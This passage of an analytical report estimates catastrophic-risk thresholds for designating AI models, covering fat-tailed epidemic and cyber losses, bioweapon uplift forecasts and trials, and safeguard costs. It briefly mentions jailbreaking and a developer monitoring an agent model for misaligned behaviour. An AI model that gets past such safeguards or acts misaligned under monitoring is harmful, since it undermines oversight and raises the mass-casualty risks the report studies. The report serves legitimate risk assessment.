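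## Fat-tailed losses and what they do to an average

In the formula for the averted harm, H, the loss per attack is an average over small and very large attacks. The epidemic and cyberattack records contain few very large events, and the worst possible ones may be missing. How much their absence matters depends on how quickly the probability of a loss falls as the loss grows.

### Power laws and their exponents

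Under a power law, an event ten times as large is always less likely by the same factor. The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution. It starts at a minimum loss L, and the probability that a loss X exceeds some larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (L / x)^α,

where α is the tail exponent. With α = 1.5, an event ten times as large is about 32 times less likely. With α = 0.5, it is only about three times less likely. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, use a broader definition, under which losses need to follow this pattern only approximately and only when they are large.

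The exponent determines whether large events dominate the average. Suppose every epidemic in question kills at least 10,000 people. With α = 1.5, epidemics with 100,000 to 1 million deaths are ten times as deadly as those with 10,000 to 100,000 but 32 times rarer, so they add about a third as much to the average. Each further tenfold step adds a third as much again, and the total settles down. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the formula:

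average = L × α / (α − 1).

For a minimum of 10,000 deaths and α = 1.5, the average is 30,000 deaths. With α = 0.5, each tenfold step in deaths adds about three times as much to the average as the step before, so the sum grows without limit. The average is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

Epidemics can produce such tails because they grow by multiplication. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that deaths can follow a power law even when the growth rate behind them has a thin tail. Suppose an outbreak has killed 10,000 people and its death toll doubles a few more times before it ends, with each extra doubling less likely than the last by a constant factor. With an average of one more doubling, α is about 1.4. With an average of three more, α is about 0.5. A fairly small difference in how soon people are assumed to contain an outbreak can therefore determine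 whether the uncapped average is finite.

### How the cap sets the average

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite. If C is the largest possible death toll and the distribution excludes anything above it, the average becomes

average = [α / (1 − α)] × L^α × (C^(1 − α) − L^(1 − α)) / (1 − (L / C)^α).

When α = 0.5, the average simplifies to the square root of L × C. A minimum (L) of 10,000 deaths and a cap (C) of 100 million give an average of √(10,000 × 100,000,000) = 1 million deaths. Raising the cap to 8 billion, roughly everyone alive, raises the average to about 9 million.

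| Tail exponent | No cap | Cap of 100 million | Cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30,000 | 29,700 | 30,000 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 92,000 | 136,000 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 1 million | 8.9 million |

The choice of cap barely affects the average when α = 1.5, but when α = 0.5 it changes the average ninefold and moves the designation threshold with it, even though the relative frequency of all the smaller epidemics stays the same. In that case, if an analyst chooses a cap of 100 million because it looks like a reasonable worst case, that choice largely determines both the average and the threshold.

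The average also depends on how epidemics that would exceed the cap are treated. The formula assumes that they do not happen. If they happen but stop at the cap, the averages for α = 0.5 double to 2 million and 18 million. With the 18 million average, about one epidemic in 900 kills everyone. Chen and Wang warn that bounding an infinite-mean model in different ways can give varying or even misleading results. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) reports that reinsurers limit their cover when α is 1 or less. That caps the reinsurer's loss but leaves the rest with the victims, so it is no reason to cap H.

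The average of past events is a poor estimate of the true average. With α = 0.5 and a cap of 8 billion deaths, the true average is 8.9 million, but half of all epidemics kill fewer than 40,000 people. Fewer than one in 100 kills more than 100 million, but these account for 89% of the average. A record of 20 epidemics has an 84% chance of containing none of these large ones, and such records average only 1 million deaths per epidemic, about a ninth of the true figure. A record that does contain one will usually overstate the average, since a single epidemic with 1 billion deaths adds 50 million to the average of a 20-epidemic record. This arithmetic underlies the "Lucretius problem" that Carpenter and colleagues describe.

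### What the exponent is for pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They first rescaled the death tolls so that the maximum possible toll, the world population of 7.7 billion, became infinity. This barely changes the recorded tolls; the Black Death's rises from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. They then fitted a curve with a power-law tail to the 25 epidemics above 200,000 deaths and converted the result back to the original scale, which gave an average that accounted for this maximum.

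In their April 2020 preprint, Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent of about 0.62 for epidemic deaths. They put the average death toll of epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people at 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The 20.1 million figure appears to be too low, because their formula gives about 57 million with the parameters they report. It gives 20.1 million only with the scale parameter for all 72 epidemics, which already allows for the smaller ones. Correcting this would raise their average for all epidemics from 7 million to about 20 million.

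The exponent's reported standard error implies a rough 95% range of 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values with a finite uncapped average. Cirillo and Taleb also randomly changed each death toll by up to 20% and, separately, removed up to seven epidemics at a time. The exponent stayed below 1 in both checks, but neither can correct for epidemics missing from the list.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, thinks many epidemics are missing from the list. It has only one between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. He names ten Spanish epidemics that it leaves out, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Large epidemics are more likely to have been recorded, so these gaps make the tail look fatter than it was.

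Corral's main objection is that a lognormal distribution fits the data just as well. A lognormal's tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so its average is always finite. When he simulated 72 epidemics from a lognormal, he could not tell the results from the real record. The fitted exponent also rises as he restricts the data to larger epidemics, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and past 1 for the very largest. A lognormal would produce this drift, whereas the exponent of a true power law would stay stable. The usual estimator cannot distinguish the two distributions because it assumes a power law.

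Corral argues that the historical data cannot confirm a power law, but he does not claim that one is implausible. A simple model of contagion gives a power law with α = 0.5 if people fight an epidemic until each case infects about one other person.

The uncapped average depends heavily on the choice of distribution. For an epidemic that has already killed 1 million people, Corral gives an expected final toll of 21 million from the 18 such epidemics on record, 109 million from his lognormal, and infinity from a power law with an exponent below 1. More than half of the lognormal figure comes from epidemics that would kill over 8 billion people. Leaving out those impossible events lowers it to roughly 50 million. A power law with α = 0.62 and the same cap gives about 48 million. The dispute over the shape of the tail therefore matters much less once the living population limits the loss, and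 both capped averages are more than twice the recorded average.

### The weight of epidemics above 100 million deaths

In the historical estimates that Righetti compared, leaving out epidemics that killed more than 100 million people cut the usual range of averages from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million. If each end comes from the same source in both ranges, those epidemics account for 60% to 75% of the average.

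Epidemics that large count for much less in Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths. They contribute only about 3% of the average of the lognormal fitted earlier to his range of 0.1 million to 10 million. That may be right for a lone attacker using a known virus, but it depends on a judgement about what attackers can do. An additional 1% chance of an epidemic that kills 200 million people would add 2 million expected deaths, nearly doubling his figure.

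### What the exponent is for cyber losses

Early studies of cyber losses counted stolen records. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per incident, and it was the same across types and sizes of organisation. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a lognormal and a capped power law fitted hacking incidents since 2014 equally well. The number of identities that exist is a natural cap. Neither result gives an exponent for monetary losses, because the cost per record varies so much.

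Studies of monetary losses disagree. Chen and Wang cite estimates by Eling and co-authors of 0.6 to 0.7 for the exponent of cyber losses. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) estimated it from 3,792 losses between 2008 and 2020, most of them in the United States. Their estimates were mostly below 0.5 across incident types and industries, and they concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean. But they could use fewer than 3% of the incidents in their database, because the others lacked a dollar loss or details of the company. If large losses are more likely to become public, the sample will contain too many of them.

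*Building up Cyber Resilience* reaches the opposite conclusion from 60,985 complaints to the French police. Its preferred method gives an exponent of 1.24, which implies a finite average. Two standard methods give 1.02 and 1.04, with margins of error that extend below 1. The largest loss was about €8 million, and most of the complaints above €500 concerned fraud, so the data contain little information about an attack that shuts down thousands of companies.

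Extending these exponents to catastrophes is speculative, but it shows why they matter. The table starts at a loss of $800 million, Johansmeyer's minimum for a cyber catastrophe, and caps losses at either the loss in the Lloyd's payments scenario or a year of world output.

| Tail exponent | Average with a cap of $3.5 trillion | Average with a cap of $105 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | $3.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
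| 0.65 | $27 billion | $90 billion |

The events on Johansmeyer's list average $14.8 billion, which lies between the two rows and does not favour either. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concedes that nobody can be sure that an infinite-mean model produced a real dataset. Nobody can be sure that a finite-mean model produced it either. Every dataset has a finite average, so finding one is no evidence that α is above 1.

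### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The averages above become infinite because very large death tolls are too common. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that an expected loss can also become infinite because of the way economists value consumption. Its "dismal theorem" concerns how much people should give up today to secure one more unit of consumption in an uncertain future.

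The argument is that people have only a finite number of observations from which to estimate how widely future growth could vary, so they remain uncertain about it. Allowing for that uncertainty turns a thin-tailed distribution for growth into a fat-tailed one. Very large falls in consumption are still unlikely, but their probability is no longer negligible.

Weitzman then uses a standard utility function, in which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, where η measures aversion to risk. That value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Its expected value is the sum of its values in each outcome, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

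Suppose, as an invented example, that η = 2 and that the probability of a fall in consumption is inversely proportional to the cube of its size on a logarithmic scale, with the probability set to 1 for a fall to a tenth of today's level.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra unit | Relative probability of falling that far | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1/8 | 1,250 |
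| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1/27 | 37,000 |

Each row is less likely than the one above but adds more to the sum, so the sum never converges. The tail exponent here is 3, which would give a finite average if the analyst were counting deaths. In Weitzman's model, no finite exponent is high enough to make the average finite, because the value of consumption grows exponentially along the logarithmic scale while the probability falls only as a power.

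Weitzman kept the expected loss finite by putting a floor under consumption, and he did not recommend spending an infinite amount. He linked the floor to a VSL-like parameter, which reflects what society would pay to avoid a small chance of the worst outcome. The expected loss is finite for any finite value of this parameter, but his theorem shows that it grows without limit as the parameter does. Nobody has observed what the survival of a civilisation is worth, so Weitzman feared that an assumption about the worst case would determine the result of the whole analysis.

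### The replies and what survives them

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption nears zero. The second condition is hard to accept because it implies that society should give up almost everything to remove even a minute chance of losing all consumption, yet people take small risks with their own lives for modest benefits.

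Robert Pindyck, in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), capped the value of an extra unit of consumption, which removes the infinity. A thin-tailed distribution can then even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one if it gives enough probability to moderately bad outcomes. Antony Millner, in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013), also traced the problem to the utility function. He showed that a more general function can avoid the infinity, but the answer still depends on ethical choices about how to value very bad outcomes.

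These replies defeat the infinite result, which would not apply to H anyway because H multiplies a finite number of deaths by a finite VSL. At the US health department's central value of $14.1 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost about $113,000 trillion. In the earlier example, where H was 2% of the loss per attack and safeguards cost $2 billion, even an attack certain to kill everyone would leave the designation threshold at about one in a million, which is above zero but too low to be useful.

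Weitzman's concern about the worst case still applies, in a weaker form. Deaths cannot exceed the living population, but nobody knows how close to that limit an attack could come, and with an exponent below 1 the average depends heavily on how close. Taleb concludes that decisions about pandemics should not rest on an expected average unless there is a real reason to treat the case as different. Other decision rules avoid averages, but someone who still wants an average should report H both with and without events above 100 million deaths, and separately justify the probability assigned to the larger events.

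### Why several catastrophes need a joint assessment

Martin and Pindyck first warned against assessing catastrophes one at a time in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). They found that the usual test, which approves every project whose benefit exceeds its cost, can fail when the projects are large.

Let w be the share of consumption that people would give up for good to avert one catastrophe on its own, and let τ be the share it would actually cost. With η = 2, Martin and Pindyck's measures of benefit and cost are

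B = 1 / (1 − w) − 1 and K = 1 / (1 − τ) − 1.

The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s).

Benefits add up, while costs multiply. Each sacrifice leaves people poorer, so the next one hurts more.

Suppose society faces ten identical catastrophes. Averting any one of them is worth 10% of consumption and costs 6%, so all ten pass the usual test. But once society has averted six, averting the seventh improves matters by 6.7% on this measure, against a cost of 6.4%. Averting the eighth would improve matters by only 6.3%, so the best policy is to avert seven and accept the other three. Adding up the separate valuations would also imply that people would give up all their consumption to avert all ten, when the true figure is 53%.

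Adding another catastrophe to the list can therefore change the choice of which ones to avert. For example, if a model raises the risks of both a pandemic and a cyberattack, it makes sense to assess the two together, since the same safeguards may reduce both.

For a single AI model, the correction is usually modest. Safeguards that cost $2 billion take about 0.002% of a year's world output, too little to make further sacrifices noticeably more painful. Their benefit could still be smaller than it looks in isolation. In the example, averting the eighth catastrophe is worth a little over half what it would be worth alone, which would nearly double the designation threshold. The interaction matters much more for a long delay to all frontier AI, which could cost several per cent of output and compete directly with other ways of preventing mass deaths.

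## Expert forecasts and experiments on how much AI raises the probability of attack

Natural epidemics and past cyberattacks give some idea of how large a loss could be, but they are much less useful for estimating how much an AI model raises the yearly probability of an attack. No terrorist has started a large epidemic, but 50 years without such an attack would be unsurprising whether the yearly probability were 0.15% or 1%. Analysts therefore break the route to an attack into steps and estimate each one, or ask forecasters for the overall probability. Experiments can check some of the steps.

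### Righetti's chain of six estimates

The GovAI model by Righetti covers one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a virus that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states, larger groups and diseases that do not spread from person to person, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the biological risk from an AI model with the capabilities in question. The model multiplies six numbers:

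expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people of a given type, and L is the share of them who could make the virus in a laboratory. O is the share of that group who could also get materials and avoid being stopped, R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the probability that an attempt becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti compares today's risk with a scenario in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. In the second, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Arrows in the table mark the values that change.

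| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could do the rest (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for every group. Righetti's tables label O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the results fit only if O is the share who get through.

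Without AI, 52,000 graduates could carry out an attack (20 million × 1% × 26%). At 0.03 per million, the probability that one of them tries is about 0.16% a year. The total for all three groups is 0.81%, and a fifth of that is 0.16%. The same calculation with AI gives 1.1%. Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each number at random from its range and multiplies them to show how uncertain the result is.

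Most of the rise in probability depends on things the laboratory trial would not measure. Changing only the graduates' success rate, from 1% to 11%, raises the yearly probability to about 0.47%, a third of the full increase. Righetti also assumes that AI would help PhDs and the general public in the laboratory, which raises the probability to 0.69%. The rest, nearly half of the increase, comes from assuming that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try once success looked more likely. That assumption is plausible, but testing an AI model cannot confirm it.

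Righetti considers the numbers of people and the severity of epidemics the best-supported parts of the model. He considers the rate at which people would try (R) and the availability of a suitable virus (E) the weakest. For PhDs, R ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million, a factor of 100. The 20% for E draws heavily on private conversations with experts, which readers cannot check. When Righetti consulted a separate survey on whether a suitable virus design exists, the answers fell into two distant clusters, so a middle value represents few respondents.

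### From deaths to $100 billion

In the simulations, AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per death, the 12,000 extra deaths cost $105 billion, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion. The US health department's central value of $14.1 million would give $169 billion. Neither figure includes lost output or illness. The 14,000 is the median of the simulations, which is why it is well below the 26,000 you get by multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million.

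The $105 billion combines the rise in probability with the loss per attack, so it replaces the first two factors in the formula for the averted harm, H. If we keep the values invented earlier for the other two factors, with safeguards averting half the loss and four years of exposure, H is $210 billion. If the safeguards cost $2 billion, the designation threshold is just under 1%.

| | Righetti, without AI | Righetti, with AI | Reviewers, without AI | Reviewers, with AI |
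|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The brackets show 90% intervals. Righetti's conclusion gives a yearly cost with AI of $10 billion to $1 trillion, and a range of 1,000 to 250,000 deaths. The $1 trillion figure is too low, because 250,000 deaths at $8.75 million each come to $2.2 trillion. GovAI's web page for the report has a different abstract, which gives a rise in the probability of attack from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. That is $12 million per death, with fewer deaths but higher damages than the report's central estimates.

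A second scenario adds an AI system that can help identify new viruses. The yearly probability rises only slightly further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 and the extra cost to about $440 billion. This is mostly because Righetti assumes that each epidemic caused by such a virus would kill more people.

### What the reviewers' agreement is worth

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Each gave a range for every parameter, saw what those ranges implied, and then gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. They also saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own.

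The reviewers' median estimates imply 6,000 extra deaths a year, at a cost of about $53 billion. That is half of Righetti's death toll, but the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which makes their estimates less independent as support. Righetti acknowledges this trade-off between informing people and anchoring them. The reviewers also disagreed more than the similar medians suggest, since some of their ranges did not overlap. Their uncertainty grew with each step of the estimate. The typical range covered a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the probability of an epidemic and 1,000 for deaths.

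Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. For the six specialists alone, the median probability tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, even though nothing in the scenario makes an epidemic milder. This mismatch can arise because each median is taken separately, and a different person can give the middle answer each time. Subtracting the median expected deaths gives 2,000 extra deaths, a sixth of Righetti's figure. It would be better to calculate each person's increase first and then combine the increases.

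### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

Another approach is to ask for the overall probability directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then revised their estimates for 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached particular capabilities.

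The median expert's initial forecast was 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in laboratory experiments. Experts raised their forecasts by similar amounts for several other capabilities, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast should then have been 1.5%. Yet a different panel, which the institute surveyed later that year about nearly the same risk, again gave a median of 0.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the panels contained different people, but it suggests that a forecast conditional on an achievement that seems distant may not hold once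 the achievement arrives. Someone who thinks a test result is years away may picture AI that is also much more capable in every other respect.

The survey also gives one of the few estimates of how much safeguards would help. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first is keeping frontier models closed and protecting them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The second is requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 90%.

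That is much higher than the 50% in the invented example, but a company should not use 90% for its own decision. The company cannot make DNA suppliers screen orders or stop competitors from releasing their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model without the developer's safeguards. Designation should be based on the share that one company's safeguards would avert if everyone else carried on as before, which could be far smaller.

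### Who answered, and how far they disagreed

*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a forum post, objects that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 46 finished, a response rate of 3%. The institute told them the survey would take 5 to 15 hours, and people who already worry about engineered pandemics are more likely to give up that much time. Generalist forecasters, whom the institute chose for their forecasting record, gave similar answers. This is some reassurance, but they may have relied on the same published arguments. The response rate is a good reason not to treat 0.3% as the view of biologists in general, though it does not show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

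The error bars in the institute's summary show the uncertainty in the median, which can be small even when people disagree widely. In the later survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at or below 0.005% and a quarter put it at or above 1%, so the middle half of the answers covered a factor of 200.

### Testing the laboratory step

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, one step toward a biological attack. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus, with the materials but minimal instructions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models from summer 2025. The researchers had arranged for some models' biological safeguards to be removed.

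Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the group without AI (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have nearly erased the difference.

So few successes leave a wide range of possible effects. A rough 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7. The trial would almost certainly have detected a fivefold increase in the success rate, but it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends designing such studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and gives a fivefold increase as an example. The trial was large enough to meet that standard for a fivefold increase, but much too small for a company that would act on a doubling.

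A later analysis pooled results across the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a fall of about a quarter) to 2.62. An attacker has to complete a sequence of tasks, so a small error in the estimate for one task becomes a large error for the whole sequence. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely on each of three independent tasks, completing all three would become 2.7 times as likely. At 0.74 per task, completing all three would become 0.4 times as likely.

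The result is still evidence against a large effect from mid-2025 models. Righetti's scenario requires a rise of 10 percentage points, which is outside the rough interval. The experiment is an imperfect match for Righetti's test, in which graduates would work for three months on a complete influenza virus. But it is the closest match available, and it provides no evidence that these models had reached the threshold.

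Novices do much better with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The laboratory trial used models released around the same time as o3, which had already matched the best virologists on a written test. Good answers evidently did not make novices competent in the laboratory within eight weeks, so a written test score is a poor substitute for L in Righetti's chain.

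No published laboratory trial of novices appears to have used 2026 models, so the experiment tested models about a year older than those companies now have to judge. The newer evidence concerns planning by specialists. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though the evaluators considered none of the plans fully workable. These results show that recent models can help experts plan, but not whether a novice could now finish the laboratory work.

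### How the forecasters did, and what they concluded

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results in advance.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

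The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who do this work every day underestimate how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this doesn't prove that generalists forecast better than specialists. But it does show that the kind of people who supply estimates for these models can be very wrong, and most of the other estimates have never been checked.

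Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but some of this agreement may come from copying, because they had also seen each other's forecasts.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would imply. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. This slightly more than doubles the risk, whereas Righetti estimates that a smaller improvement in the laboratory would multiply it by seven. Much of the difference arises because the survey includes accidents and attackers of every kind, many of whom gain little from help aimed at novices, so AI barely changes a large part of its starting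 risk. The absolute increases, which are the figures that enter H, are 0.4 percentage points in the survey and 0.9 in Righetti's estimate, a difference of only about a factor of two.

The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The 2030 figure deserves little confidence, given how quickly AI passed the virology test that most of the earlier panel had expected it to pass only after 2030.

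### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

Cyber risk needs a different chain, because attacks are already common. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published nine models, each for a different combination of attacker, target and method. In each one,

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

They first estimated these factors without AI, using case studies and reports on current threats, and an expert reviewed each model. They then estimated how each factor would change if AI reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of cybersecurity tasks. For one of the nine models, nine cybersecurity specialists gave these estimates in a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, discuss their differences and answer again. For the other eight, they had language models play the part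 of experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible values. They then combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation.

The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), explains that linking benchmark scores to real attacks lets researchers estimate a new model's risk from its score without gathering the experts again. But any error in that link carries over to the estimate for every later model.

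AI at the level of 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly further on the assumption that AI could reliably complete every task in the two benchmarks. All four factors contributed, and neither weak nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

Modest increases in each factor can multiply into a large increase in damage. Suppose 100 groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, with a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the expected damage rises to $506 million. If the true increase in each factor is only a quarter, it rises to $244 million. Halving the estimated increase in each factor therefore cuts the extra damage by almost two-thirds.

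The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, and they disagreed more on harder benchmark tasks. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the humans but often much lower quantities, and they were more certain. This is a serious weakness because eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts, who were compared directly with people only once. If the humans were nearer the truth, the estimates from the other eight models are probably too low.

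The models measure risk in dollars of economic damage a year, the unit needed for H. But Murray and colleagues present the main findings as relative increases and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. There is no total across the nine scenarios to compare with Righetti's $100 billion, and adding them up would be wrong because they are examples chosen from a much larger set of possible attacks. The models also predate OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

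For now, the models are more useful for showing analysts which factor to investigate. Analysts can also check them against yearly damage records, which they can't do with the biological forecasts. A model that predicts ten times as much damage is wrong if the records show no change.

### How two expert estimates came to differ by millions

Careful experts can reach very different estimates when they multiply the probabilities of steps that nobody has observed together. This happened in an older argument about the safety of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful to study it. The two sides disagreed about how likely such work on influenza was to start a pandemic by accident.

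In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each high-containment laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a wider outbreak. They used US records to estimate the probability of a laboratory infection, about 0.2% per laboratory per year, and multiplied it by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak.

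Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in Rotterdam did this kind of research, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He estimated that his own laboratory would cause roughly one pandemic every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimated rates are about 3 million to 33 million times as high.

Lipsitch and Inglesby disagreed with Fouchier first about which laboratories to use as evidence. They used an average over many laboratories, but Fouchier argued that his was much safer than average because it had extra containment, vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine arrangements. His objection is reasonable, but it was unclear how much to lower the estimate because very little data existed on how often those precautions fail.

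The larger difference came from multiplying the precautions' failure rates together. If three precautions each fail one time in ten and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a single mistake can defeat all three. For example, a worker who does not notice the exposure never takes the drugs or enters quarantine. If one accident in a hundred involves a mistake like this, all three precautions fail together at least one time in a hundred. Fouchier also thought it much less likely that an infected worker would pass the virus on.

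Accepting a figure as low as one in 33 billion also requires almost complete confidence in the analysis behind it. If there is a 99.99% chance that Fouchier was right and a 0.01% chance that the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures was right, the overall risk is about one in 100 million a year. That is 330 times Fouchier's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that he was wrong.

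Righetti cites the argument over Fouchier's numbers, along with a similar one about nuclear terrorism, to warn that experts using similar models can reach vastly different conclusions. The AI forecasts involve the same kinds of choices. An analyst has to decide which past crimes resemble an attack with a virus, how much each barrier reduces the chance of success, and whether AI that weakens one barrier also weakens the next. In Righetti's scenario, for example, AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, but Righetti leaves O unchanged on the assumption that better planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the extra people who get that far.

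The point about confidence also applies to designation. Suppose a developer thinks Righetti's 0.9-point rise has a 10% chance of being right, and that a model with the capability otherwise adds no risk. The developer should still use a rise of 0.09 points. By Righetti's figures, that means about 1,200 extra deaths a year, or $10.5 billion.

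## How far the cost ratio and the threshold move when the inputs change

The designation threshold, p* = S / H, is as sensitive to the safeguard cost, S, as to the averted harm, H. No developer appears to have published a total for S, so an analyst has to estimate it from scattered figures.

### What safeguards cost

A developer's costs differ from society's. If H counts everyone's deaths, S should count everyone's losses, and the two lists overlap only in part.

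| Part of S | Cost to the developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | Computing and staff | The same computing and staff, which could have done other work |
| Wrongly refused requests | Customers who leave | The help users lose, minus what they get from another model |
| Delay | Lost sales, some of them to rivals | Benefits that arrive later |

The best data are on screening. Anthropic checks requests to its Claude models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for attempts to get help with weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7%. The second version adds about 1%. It checks all traffic with little extra computing by reusing calculations the main model has already made, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Monitoring a model that acts on its own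 with software tools seems to cost more. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misaligned behaviour, at what OpenAI calls a significant computing cost. Constantin's figure for OpenAI's new monitoring was about 20%.

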